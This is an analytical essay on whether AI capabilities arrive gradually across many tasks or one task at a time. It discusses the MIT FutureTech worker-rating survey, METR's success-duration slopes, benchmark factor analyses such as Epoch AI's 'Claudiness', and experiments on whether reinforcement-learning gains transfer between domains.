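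By May 2026, Google had announced that a team of AI agents built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, objected that the supposed single prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and that student operating systems are easy to find online, so the agents might have copied or remembered one. The project therefore gave little evidence about whether the agents could write new kinds of software. But Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues also saw "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

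Other people changed their views more. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how opinion reversed as Wiblin was finishing an episode on why people had become less optimistic about fast progress. One of his examples was Karpathy, who had said in October 2025 that good AI agents would take another decade. But a change of mind about how soon agents will work is only weak evidence about whether AI becomes capable of many tasks at the same time. Someone who thinks tasks fall one by one should expect software agents to succeed first, because code is so easy to check.

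### Evidence that would count against the view

Strong gains on tasks that developers neither trained for nor collected data on would be much better evidence. Cotra thinks companies may be able to achieve such gains. In her illustration, a system that has practised ten million times on video games might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world projects to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. She suspects a few general weaknesses hold back today's systems, such as not noticing their own errors and needing too many examples to learn something new. If developers fixed those, the systems' uneven abilities might even out all at once.

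Narayanan agreed that this kind of transfer would count against his view, and named some results that would change his mind. One was a system that learned, entirely or mostly in the lab, a practical skill such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. Another was a general personal assistant that could send emails and book flights well enough for people to want to use it. A reliable agent would count even if it were at first too slow and expensive to sell, because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

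Transfer is hard to test cleanly because AI companies rarely disclose what they train on. If a new model became good at drafting legal complaints, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the skill had carried over from other tasks or the company had paid lawyers to write thousands of examples. Cotra and Narayanan discussed getting around this by giving a model a phrasebook for a language absent from its training data and seeing how well it learns. Cotra found the existing version of this test unsatisfying because the model never became fluent. Benchmark scores are similarly hard to interpret, since they could rise together because of a shared skill or because companies invest in everything at once.

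## The view that performance rises broadly but gradually

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (July 2026), by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech research group, is the main evidence for the view that AI is improving gradually at most text-based work at once. The researchers showed AI systems' output on thousands of tasks to people who do the same work for a living, rather than relying on benchmarks. They describe the pace of improvement as rapid, but they found steady gains across many tasks instead of sudden jumps on a few.

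The title names two possibilities. In a crashing wave, AI capability surges on a narrow set of tasks, and workers see systems quickly go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, success rates climb steadily across a wide range of tasks. In *How will AI automation hit*, Murray quotes the lead author, Matthias Mertens, who compares the two to what happens to people standing on a beach. A crashing wave suddenly knocks over a few people, whereas Mertens sees "the water rising around everyone, step by step".

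A crashing wave describes progress that is abrupt and narrow, while a rising tide describes progress that is gradual and broad. Neither metaphor fits sudden progress on every task or gradual progress on one task after another.

Mertens and colleagues distinguish waves from tides by the success-duration slope, which is how steeply a system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In a wave the slope is steep, so the system succeeds at almost every task below a certain length and fails at almost every task above it. A modest improvement then moves a whole range of tasks from failure to success. In a tide the slope is shallow, and the same improvement raises success a little on tasks of every length.

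### How workers judged the answers

The researchers started with 18,786 tasks from O\*NET. They had GPT-4 estimate how much time a text-only language model could save on each, much as occupational exposure studies do, and kept the 11,768 tasks with estimated savings of at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote scenarios, or "instances", of about 150 words for these tasks, each with all the information needed for an answer. The July results cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 instances.

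Five language models answered each instance in no more than 700 words. They came from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. The researchers used Prolific, an online survey platform, to recruit judges with at least six months' experience in the occupation. The judges confirmed that the scenario was realistic, estimated how long the task would take a person, and rated the five answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them. The researchers didn't tell them that AI had written the answers.

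A score of 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits. An 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Answers scoring 4 to 6 are useful but need editing, and anything lower needs substantial or complete rework.

One five-minute task was to write out three restaurant bills by hand because the till had stopped working. A worker marked down an answer that charged $6 for half a plate of calamari, when the happy-hour discount made it $3. At the other extreme, a worker estimated that it would take a week to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees. The median task took 2.75 hours.

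The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the responses they first collected because people had failed attention checks, rushed through pages or contradicted themselves. The final set has 60,845 ratings.

### What they found

Workers considered 60% of the answers usable without edits. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Many of the answers that failed came close to passing. At least nine in ten answers scored 4 or more, so few were useless.

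On tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, the success rate of the best models at the time rose steadily from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Gains were similar on tasks that take anywhere from five minutes to 24 hours, at about 8 to 10 percentage points a year. At that pace, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

Models from 2025 did better than older ones by nearly the same amount in log-odds at every task length. The advantage of large models over small ones shrank as tasks got longer. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine their parts, which size alone doesn't provide.

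They also compared 22 job families, O\*NET's broad groups of occupations. Success rates ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair, which included only tasks that a written answer could address, not the repairs themselves. This gap is 0.81 in log-odds. The best models gained about 0.41 a year, so legal work was roughly two years behind the text-based repair work. This comparison is the study's best evidence for clustered arrival, because it covers different kinds of work instead of different lengths of task.

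A preliminary version from April 2026 had less than a third as many ratings.

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Ratings | Over 17,000 | 60,845 |
| Fall in log-odds for a tenfold longer task | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Success in legal work | 46.8% | 49.8% |
| Success in installation, maintenance and repair | 72.5% | 69.0% |
| Time for feasible task length to double | 3.8 months | 2.7 months |
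| Projected success on most tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

The job families looked more alike with more data. The biggest change was in personal care and service, which had been the clearest exception to the rising tide. In the results that Mertens and colleagues published in April, its log-odds of success fell by 0.93 for a tenfold increase in task length, compared with only 0.39 in their July results. The April estimate came from 485 ratings and the July one from 1,770, so the exception seems to have been largely due to chance.

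### Two very different slopes

METR's software tests give a much steeper slope. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports an average drop in log-odds of roughly 0.6 for each doubling of task length. A tenfold increase in length is about 3.3 doublings, so it lowers the log-odds by about 2.0, compared with 0.27 in the survey of workers.

Suppose that a system succeeds 60% of the time on one-hour tasks, which is log-odds of 0.41.

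| Task length | Success with the survey's slope | Success with METR's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 17% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 3% |

The survey's slope is only 0.08 per doubling of task length. METR doesn't calculate time horizons for a benchmark if more than half of the models have slopes below 0.25, because human time is then too weak a predictor of difficulty. The survey's results show why this rule is sensible. The equation Mertens and colleagues fitted predicts that the best models of mid-2025 would succeed half the time on tasks of about 1,400 hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks shorter than three minutes.

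The doubling time of 2.7 months is misleading for the same reason. It looks faster than the four to seven months METR found for software, but on such a flat curve, doubling the feasible task length adds only about two percentage points to the success rate. The researchers prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

The gain in log-odds per year is a fairer comparison. A slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of four to seven months imply gains of about 1.0 to 1.8 a year on software tasks, against 0.41 in the survey. At those rates, the success rate on tasks of a given length would rise from 10% to 90% in 2.4 to 4.3 years in software, and in almost 11 years in the survey. So even the "crashing wave" in METR's results would take years to arrive. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), which announced the April results, describes that wave as a jump from almost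 never succeeding to almost always succeeding "in just a few years".

Mertens and colleagues think the difference most likely comes from the kind of task. METR's tasks, such as finding a bug, have fairly definite answers, whereas most office work can be done acceptably in many ways. But in the survey, computer and mathematical occupations had a slope of 0.29, almost the same as the overall figure. If subject matter explained the difference, these occupations should have come much closer to METR's result. How the two groups tested AI systems therefore probably matters more than the occupation.

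### What could flatten the curve

Both groups studied long tasks, but only METR required AI systems to carry them out. In the survey, an AI system asked to design a leadership programme only had to write a few hundred words about one. Someone designing a programme at work would spend much of the week interviewing managers, looking up turnover figures and revising drafts. The scenario supplied the facts and involved no colleagues, so the AI system may have had little more to do than on an hour-long task.

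A simple model in the paper helps to explain why this would matter. Suppose that a task requires a chain of critical steps, and that the number of steps grows with the task's duration raised to the power γ. An AI system can complete a certain number of steps before making a fatal mistake, and this number varies unpredictably, with a spread of σ on a logarithmic scale. The success-duration slope is then

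slope = −γ ÷ σ

If γ is near zero, longer tasks have hardly more steps than shorter ones, so the curve is flat. A test that reduces every task to one short written answer could easily have this effect.

METR found something similar when it examined tests in which AI models answer questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on those of 30 minutes to an hour. METR suspected that questions about longer videos don't take many more steps to answer, and left these tests out of its main analysis.

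Task length seems to matter more when AI systems have to act. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 interactive tasks, measuring length by the number of actions in a reference solution. Within each family, success rates fell by about 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks to the longest. Length may not have caused the whole drop, because longer tasks may also have involved more searching or stricter safety rules. This slope can't be compared directly with the others because it measures length in actions rather than hours.

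Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their format excludes work with files, software and repeated conversations. They partly answer the complaint about short replies by noting that 84% of the answers were under 600 words, so the 700-word limit rarely mattered. If the limit did constrain answers to long tasks, it would have made the slope steeper. These points don't address how much work the scenarios left out.

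*Rising Tides*, a blog review of the April version, suggests that workers may have become tired or charitable when grading long tasks. It also argues that people on Prolific, which recruits participants for AI developers, probably guessed that AI had written the answers. That guess would affect the slope only if it changed how they graded long tasks compared with short ones. Leniency about long tasks is a more serious possibility, because their flaws can be harder to spot. A weak leadership programme may look fine until the company tries it, whereas anyone can check a restaurant bill.

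The paper has some evidence that careless grading didn't flatten the curve. Grades from workers who failed one of the four attention checks produced almost exactly the same slope as grades from those who passed all four. Inattention should have made the first group's slope flatter. But careful workers could still have missed flaws that only show up later.

Errors in how long tasks take also flatten a slope, because some tasks listed as long are really short, and vice versa. *Rising Tides* calls the week allowed for the leadership programme far too generous. Mertens and colleagues simulated the effect of such errors. The curve they fitted to METR's data had a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase in duration. They then added random errors to their own survey's durations until a slope of 1.08 shrank to 0.27. This required a median error of 5.5-fold, which they considered implausible.

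This reply is weaker than it looks, because the simulation treats the reported durations as correct and adds errors to them. If the reports already contain errors, the true durations vary less than the reported ones. A rough calculation from the survey's published percentiles, allowing for this, suggests that a median error of about 2.4-fold would be enough to explain the gap. METR (2026) found that 80% of its own estimates of task length were within a factor of four of the true time, which corresponds to a median error of about twofold. If the workers' estimates were about as accurate, their errors would roughly halve the slope, which would explain part of the gap but leave a good deal of it unexplained.

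Mistakes in the ratings would flatten the slope further. Suppose raters misplaced one in five answers on each side of the line between 6 and 7. An underlying slope of about 0.49 would then show up as 0.27. With twofold errors in duration as well, the underlying slope could be close to 1. Nearly every answer has only one rating, so nobody knows how often two workers would agree, or whether one in five is realistic. Even a slope of 1 would be only half of METR's usual figure.

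Two other explanations seem less promising. One is that METR's collection includes tasks that take people only seconds, but when Mertens and colleagues left out the shortest tasks, the slope they had fitted to METR's data fell only from 1.08 to 0.99. The other is that mixing strong and weak models can flatten a curve. This may be why their slope of 1.08 is so much lower than METR's 2.0 for a typical single model, but it doesn't explain why their own survey results are flat, because the curves for most individual models in the survey were just as flat.

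METR's slope has problems too. AI systems sometimes fail very easy tasks, and METR found that these failures make the fitted curve shallower. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes with task length between two and 30 minutes, so a single slope is only an approximation, even for software. But they found that difficulty rises steadily with length between one and ten hours, where most of the survey's tasks fall. Correcting METR's figure for either problem would probably make the disagreement larger.

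### Which tasks were left out

The survey can't show that AI is improving at all work, because Mertens and colleagues chose tasks that language models could plausibly help with. They used GPT-4 to exclude 37% of the O\*NET tasks, then used GPT-5 to check that a text-only model could complete each scenario. They acknowledge this limit and make no claims about work as a whole.

The choice of tasks also explains some of the similarity between job families. A mechanic's work is very different from a lawyer's, but the difference is much smaller once the mechanic's manual tasks are removed. The two-year gap between legal work and repairers' text-based work is not evidence of when AI will be able to do physical repairs, such as fixing a lift.

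*Rising Tides* raises a further objection. GPT-4's instructions were to count technology expected within the next 12 to 24 months, so some tasks were included because of a forecast. This seems to be a strength here, because a more generous filter admits tasks that AI can't yet do and makes the sample less biased towards easy ones.

The July results may still have another bias, since they cover only 58% of the tasks the researchers selected. In the April version, Mertens and colleagues warned that their sample probably contained too many people from easy-to-survey occupations, and that hard-to-survey occupations may also be hard to automate.

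### A gradual average can hide sudden changes

The survey measures average success across many tasks, so a flat slope could be accurate without showing that individual tasks are improving gradually. As with METR's time horizon, two very different patterns can produce the same average.

Average success on tasks of a given length can rise gradually in two ways. In the first, AI systems have about a 60% chance of success on every task of that length, and the chance rises gradually for all of them. In the second, they always succeed at 60% of the tasks and always fail at the rest. As systems improve, one task after another switches from failure to success, and the average rises just as smoothly. If easy and hard tasks are spread evenly among short and long ones, the success-duration curve is flat in both cases.

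With log-odds rising by 0.41 a year, the first pattern means that the success rate on each task takes almost 11 years to go from 10% to 90%, and all tasks of the same length improve together. In the second pattern, AI becomes able to do each task suddenly, but the middle 80% of arrival dates are spread over the same 11 years. The first pattern is a rising tide, while the second is made up of thousands of small crashing waves and fits the view that tasks fall one by one.

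In the paper's formula, the slope is also flat when σ is large, meaning success depends mostly on something other than the number of steps. Tasks of the same length could then differ greatly in difficulty, and AI could become able to do them at very different times. Duration in fact explains very little of the variation in the survey's ratings.

Giving the same model the same task several times would help to separate the two patterns. When researchers did this in METR's software tests, most sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, which is closer to the second pattern. The survey's scores offer some support for the first, since most unsuccessful answers needed editing rather than replacing, and a small improvement might have been enough for many of them. But small mistakes are still a problem for a lawyer who has to correct every contract, and the survey doesn't show whether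 the same mistakes would recur, because each model answered a scenario only once.

### The projection for 2030

Mertens and colleagues expect that, if the log-odds of success keep rising at the same rate, AI will succeed at most of the survey's tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, depending on task length. The range is 85% to 96% for answers at least as good as an average worker's, and 78% to 91% for answers better than that. Nearly perfect success rates at average quality might take until about 2035. A different formula for the curve gives similar figures.

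These figures project more than four years ahead from a trend of little more than a year. The researchers call them an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow and better algorithms may become harder to find. But progress could also speed up, in which case the figures could be too low. METR noted that the doubling time for software horizons may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024.

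The projected rates also do not measure the share of jobs that AI will take over. In the survey, AI systems received all the information they needed, which employers may find difficult or expensive to provide. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) reported that, according to the research, AI would change how people work but not replace them on a large scale. The survey did not measure hiring or adoption, and substantial disruption is possible, according to the July paper. Mertens thinks gradual progress gives people time to adapt, but that depends on whether performance on individual tasks is improving as gradually as the average.

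Nobody seems to have published a check of the projection against newer models, although the survey's most recent models date from August 2025. The test would be fairly simple, since the fitted equation implies that the best models released at the end of 2026 should produce usable answers to about 81% of the 1.5-hour tasks. Researchers could also have each model answer every scenario several times to find out whether the remaining 19% consists of occasional failures on most tasks or constant failure on a few.

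## Why benchmark scores rise together

A new AI model usually beats its predecessor on many tests at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* recounts that when Google released Gemini 3, it published a table showing the model ahead of its rivals on 19 varied benchmarks. We would expect this if most skills depend on one general ability. But a company that worked on 19 skills separately could produce the same table, just as tax law and circuit design arrived together in the earlier example because developers put equal effort into both. Benchmark statistics are much better for measuring how closely scores move together than for finding out why.

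### How one number can stand in for many scores

Researchers usually study this with principal component analysis, which summarizes a large table of scores with a few numbers. Suppose six models get these percentage scores on three tests.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old A | 20 | 30 | 4 |
| Old B | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Old C | 30 | 20 | 6 |
| New D | 70 | 80 | 14 |
| New E | 75 | 75 | 15 |
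| New F | 80 | 70 | 16 |

The analysis first puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its spread. It then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model. This component gives the tests almost equal weights and accounts for about 98% of the variation, so one number per model reproduces nearly the whole table. When all the weights are positive, researchers often call the component a general factor, because a model that scores highly on it tends to do well on all the tests.

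Even a general factor this strong doesn't mean that models will reach a given threshold on all tasks at the same time, just as a single ability didn't in the Rasch example. Law and coding scores are perfectly correlated, yet the best model scores 80% in coding and only 16% in law. Subtracting the averages removed that difference before the analysis began.

Within each generation in the table, the models that are better at coding are always worse at mathematics. The second principal component, which captures as much as possible of the variation that the first one misses, reflects this trade-off, but it accounts for only 2% of the total variation because the gap between generations is so large. Pooling old and new models can therefore produce a nearly perfect general factor even if models of the same age specialise completely.

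The number of tests matters too. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation, r, then

first component's share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 63% of the variance with four tests and 51% with 39. With four unrelated tests, it would still explain 25%. Percentages from studies with different numbers of tests are therefore hard to compare.

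### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two tests put the models in the same order. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. So how models rank on a coding test predicts their ranking in mathematics almost as well as it predicts their ranking on another coding test. Some of these correlations use data from as few as five models.

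This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score based on 41 benchmarks. The benchmarks' relative difficulty is estimated from models that have taken several of them, and models that do well on the harder ones score higher. As Epoch AI explains, this makes it possible to compare models released so far apart that any single benchmark would have become too easy in between. The index also has separate versions for software engineering and mathematics.

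Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index, which then covered 39 benchmarks. The first component explained about half of the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly even across tests of science, coding and mathematics. Many scores were missing, so Epoch AI estimated them from the five most similar models. These estimates may have made the data look a little tidier than they were.

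The second component was much weaker, and only borderline distinguishable from random noise. Models scored highly on it if they were good at agentic work, such as operating a computer or doing tasks at a simulated company, and relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

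### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only improve everything at once. In a "contingent" world, skills are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

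Benchmark scores look nearly the same whether or not progress on one skill helps with others. A company with more money and computing power can work on more skills, so its models would lead on most tests even if each skill had to be improved separately.

Psychologists have had a similar dispute for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general intelligence was responsible. Other psychologists replied that the pattern also arises if each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them. The first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in people's test scores. This finding is well established, but psychologists still disagree about its cause. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies this history to language models.

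Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries also supports this explanation, though perhaps not very strongly. A company might pay for legal examples to make its model a little better at law even if skills carried over well from one field to another.

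The explanations differ most in what they imply for tasks that nobody invests in. In the deep world, AI would improve at them anyway. In the contingent world, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for", so scores would keep rising together only while developers could afford to work on everything. After that, AI would fall behind on unprofitable tasks.

### The choice of models and tests

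Early studies disagreed about how many factors underlie benchmark scores. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, according to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026). A year later, Ilić and Gignac found one factor in a sample of 591 models. According to Krakauer, it explained about 66% of the variance, and Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

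The ADeLe Team, which rates test questions by the abilities they require, thinks such disagreements arise mainly because researchers analyse different models and too narrow a range of tests. Factor analysis works only on differences between models, so a skill that every model has, or that none has, can't appear as a factor. If no current model could manage a project for six months, for example, the analysis wouldn't reveal this ability, even if the lack of it were what kept AI from doing most jobs.

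A narrow sample can also make the general factor look stronger. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,272 models on 56 subjects, from law to abstract algebra, and found a median correlation of 0.916 between subjects. But about 98% of the models were community-made variants, most of them derived from a few closely related originals, and every question was multiple choice. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, a 2026 audit of cybersecurity tests, found that the first component explained 95% of the variance, but it covered only ten models and one field. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on a more varied set of ten standard benchmarks and found that the first component explained 75%.

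Some of the factor may be model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed models from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor seemed to be a proxy for parameter count. It disappeared once the statistical model accounted for size separately. If building a larger model improves most skills, size is a real common cause, and skills that depend on it will tend to improve together. But developers could also improve skills in other ways, and those improvements may be narrower.

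The pattern is useful for predicting scores, whatever its cause. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation where the data were complete. A model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks predicted its other scores with a median error of about four percentage points. For 27 newly released models, the median error was 4.8 points using only data from before each release. However, most models had no score on most benchmarks, and many of the scores came from the companies themselves. Prediction would also work if scores rose together because of how companies divide their effort, as long as they kept dividing it in much the same way.

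### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer grouped models into four periods and analysed each period separately, using the same four tests of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models | Average correlation between tests | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
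| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The figure fell from 92% to 64% when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that until early 2024 companies mostly scaled up the same approach, which improved everything together, and that they then began to specialise.

The samples are too small to show this. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average by chance alone, so we can't infer from the 64% whether a general factor still existed among the latest models. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. The tests had also become less informative by then, because the best models were close to full marks on some of them, and small differences near the top of a scale are mostly noise.

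When Krakauer instead added models in order of release and kept the old ones, the first component stayed above 90% throughout. This is the pooling problem from the invented example. A 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost any test, so including old models raises every correlation. Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have the same weakness, because some benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 XL to Claude Opus 4.5 while others cover only about a year of releases.

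Subtracting the improvement expected from a model's release date lowered the share of variance explained by the first component from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between tests from 0.82 to 0.71, across five tests and 19 models. So time explains part of the general factor, but models that are unusually good for their age on one test still tend to be unusually good on others. These models may also be unusually large or expensive.

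As a further sign of specialisation, Krakauer reports that most correlations between the tests were negative after the first component was removed, with an average of −0.24. This is weak evidence, because removing an evenly weighted component from five tests forces each model's remaining scores to nearly cancel out. The average correlation would be about −0.25 even if the models had no tendency to specialise.

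### Does training on mathematics help with anything else?

Experiments can show whether training a model on one kind of task improves its performance on another, which correlations between benchmark scores can't establish. Several groups have run such experiments with reinforcement learning since 2025, usually starting with mathematics.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, only on mathematics problems. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition questions, rose from 13.0% to 55.7%. Its scores also rose in two areas the training did not cover, from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science questions and from 29.7% to 40.6% on coding problems.

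The training method mattered a great deal. Another copy, trained to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, did nearly as well in the competition, at 52.0%, but its coding score fell to 21.9% and its instruction-following score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. A model can evidently get much better at mathematics while getting worse at other tasks.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the mathematics-only reinforcement learning on Qwen and on Google's Gemma 3. Training changed the scores as follows, in per cent.

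| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
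| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

The two models moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics. Qwen's median change on those 14 was a gain of about two points, compared with about 12 on the four mathematics tests. Gemma's was a loss of about one point, but Gemma had gained little in mathematics, so it had little improvement to carry over to other subjects.

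In both experiments with Qwen, the gains in science and coding were 26% to 35% as large as the gain in competition mathematics. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, but the similar ratios in the two experiments suggest that some transfer took place.

Other gains are less convincing. Huan and colleagues reported that Qwen's planning score rose from 10.7% to 65.4% after training, but Cheng and colleagues measured 54.3% for the same model before any training. The untrained model could probably already do much of the planning but scored low on the first group's test, perhaps because its answers were in the wrong format. Training a model to format its answers correctly would raise its scores on many tests without making it better at the tasks.

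Cheng and colleagues attribute the mixed results to reinforcement learning making a model favour strategies that were rewarded in training. This helps with a new task if the same strategies work there, and harms performance if training suppresses the ones the task needs. After training, Qwen used an average of 2.66 distinct approaches in 16 attempts at a question, down from 3.24. About 13% of its answers used an approach that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, though the original model might have found some of these with more attempts.

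Transfer to professional subjects seems weaker. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly available models with their versions before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the fields they had trained on and lost 3.2 in others. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11 points in mathematics and 6 in coding, but lost 0.3 on tests covering law, finance, medicine and fact checking. Results varied a lot between models, and eight of the 18 got worse even in the fields they had trained on.

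The same researchers also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a different area. None improved significantly overall outside its own area. Training on mathematics helped with coding, but training on either one didn't help with the professional subjects. The copy trained on professional and other knowledge-based questions got better at mathematics but worse at the kind of question it was trained on. For training purposes, law and medicine may have less in common than mathematics and programming do.

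Other experiments also gave mixed results. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often harmed coding. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that training in one field improved results in another for nine of 12 combinations, but training in other fields did little to improve database queries. For agents that act over many steps, *Connect the Dots* (2026) reports some improvement in unfamiliar settings, while *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that performance in such settings fell as training went on.

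One possible reason is that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model has already learned from the text it was first trained on. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, coding and science, which that text covers well, benefited from training in other fields, while less well-covered fields were hard to improve this way. If this is right, both of Epoch AI's explanations could be partly true. Initial training on a wide range of text would raise most skills together, and reinforcement learning would add gains that spread only to related work.

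These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and mostly tested them on short questions. Leading developers train much larger models on many more kinds of task, and that variety may help. *SPADE* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that training in more environments improves performance in new ones. But Hu and colleagues, who compared only small models, found no sign that the larger ones transfer their gains better.

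### An experiment that could settle it

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and whose answers have not leaked into training data, then checking whether models' scores on it correlate with their general capability. But companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model, and even a strong correlation would be ambiguous.

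A developer could run a better test by making many copies of one large model and choosing at random which subjects each copy trains on. Some copies would have no training in, say, insurance claims, while others would have plenty, with the same total computing power. The result to look for is

transfer ratio = gain without training on the subject ÷ gain with training on the subject

A ratio near 1 across most subjects would support the deep explanation, and a ratio near 0 would support the contingent one. Control copies trained only to format their answers would show how much of the gain came from formatting.

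Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen on mathematics problems alone and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the first copy gained 5.9 points and the second gained 7.3, so training on mathematics alone produced a gain roughly 80% as large. On CodeContests, another set of programming problems, the gains were 2.6 and 9.2 points, or roughly 30% as large. Adding the coding problems also improved mathematics, raising the AIME 2024 score from 33.1% to 46.2%.

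Mathematics and coding are probably the easiest pair, since both reward exact, step-by-step reasoning. The ratios for work that has little in common with either, such as negotiating a lease or planning a hospital rota, matter most for the timing of automation. Repeating the experiment with larger models and more training subjects would help show whether the ratio for excluded work rises with scale. If it rose steadily towards 1, developers would eventually be able to improve models at tasks they had never trained them for. If it stayed low, developers would have to keep paying to train models for each new kind of work.

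## Whether single abilities appear suddenly

Average scores can rise steadily while models go from useless to competent at a particular task within one generation. Since 2022, researchers studying "emergence" have debated how common such jumps are and whether they are real. Most of their findings are about how abruptly abilities appear, but a few studies also compare when different abilities appear, which is relevant to whether models gain many of them at the same time.

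### Which abilities jumped, and when

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They plotted test scores for eight abilities, such as arithmetic and unscrambling words, against the number of basic arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train each model. The charts covered five families of models. In each chart, scores stayed at about the level of guessing as training compute grew, then climbed well above it.

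They also listed the amount of compute at which each ability first appeared.

| Ability | Model family | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying toxic comments | Gopher | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
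| Answering trick questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last ability took about 190 times as much compute as the first. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as it did in early 2025, that increase takes about two years. At threefold a year, it takes almost five. So although each ability appeared abruptly, they appeared at different times, which is evidence for staggered arrival.

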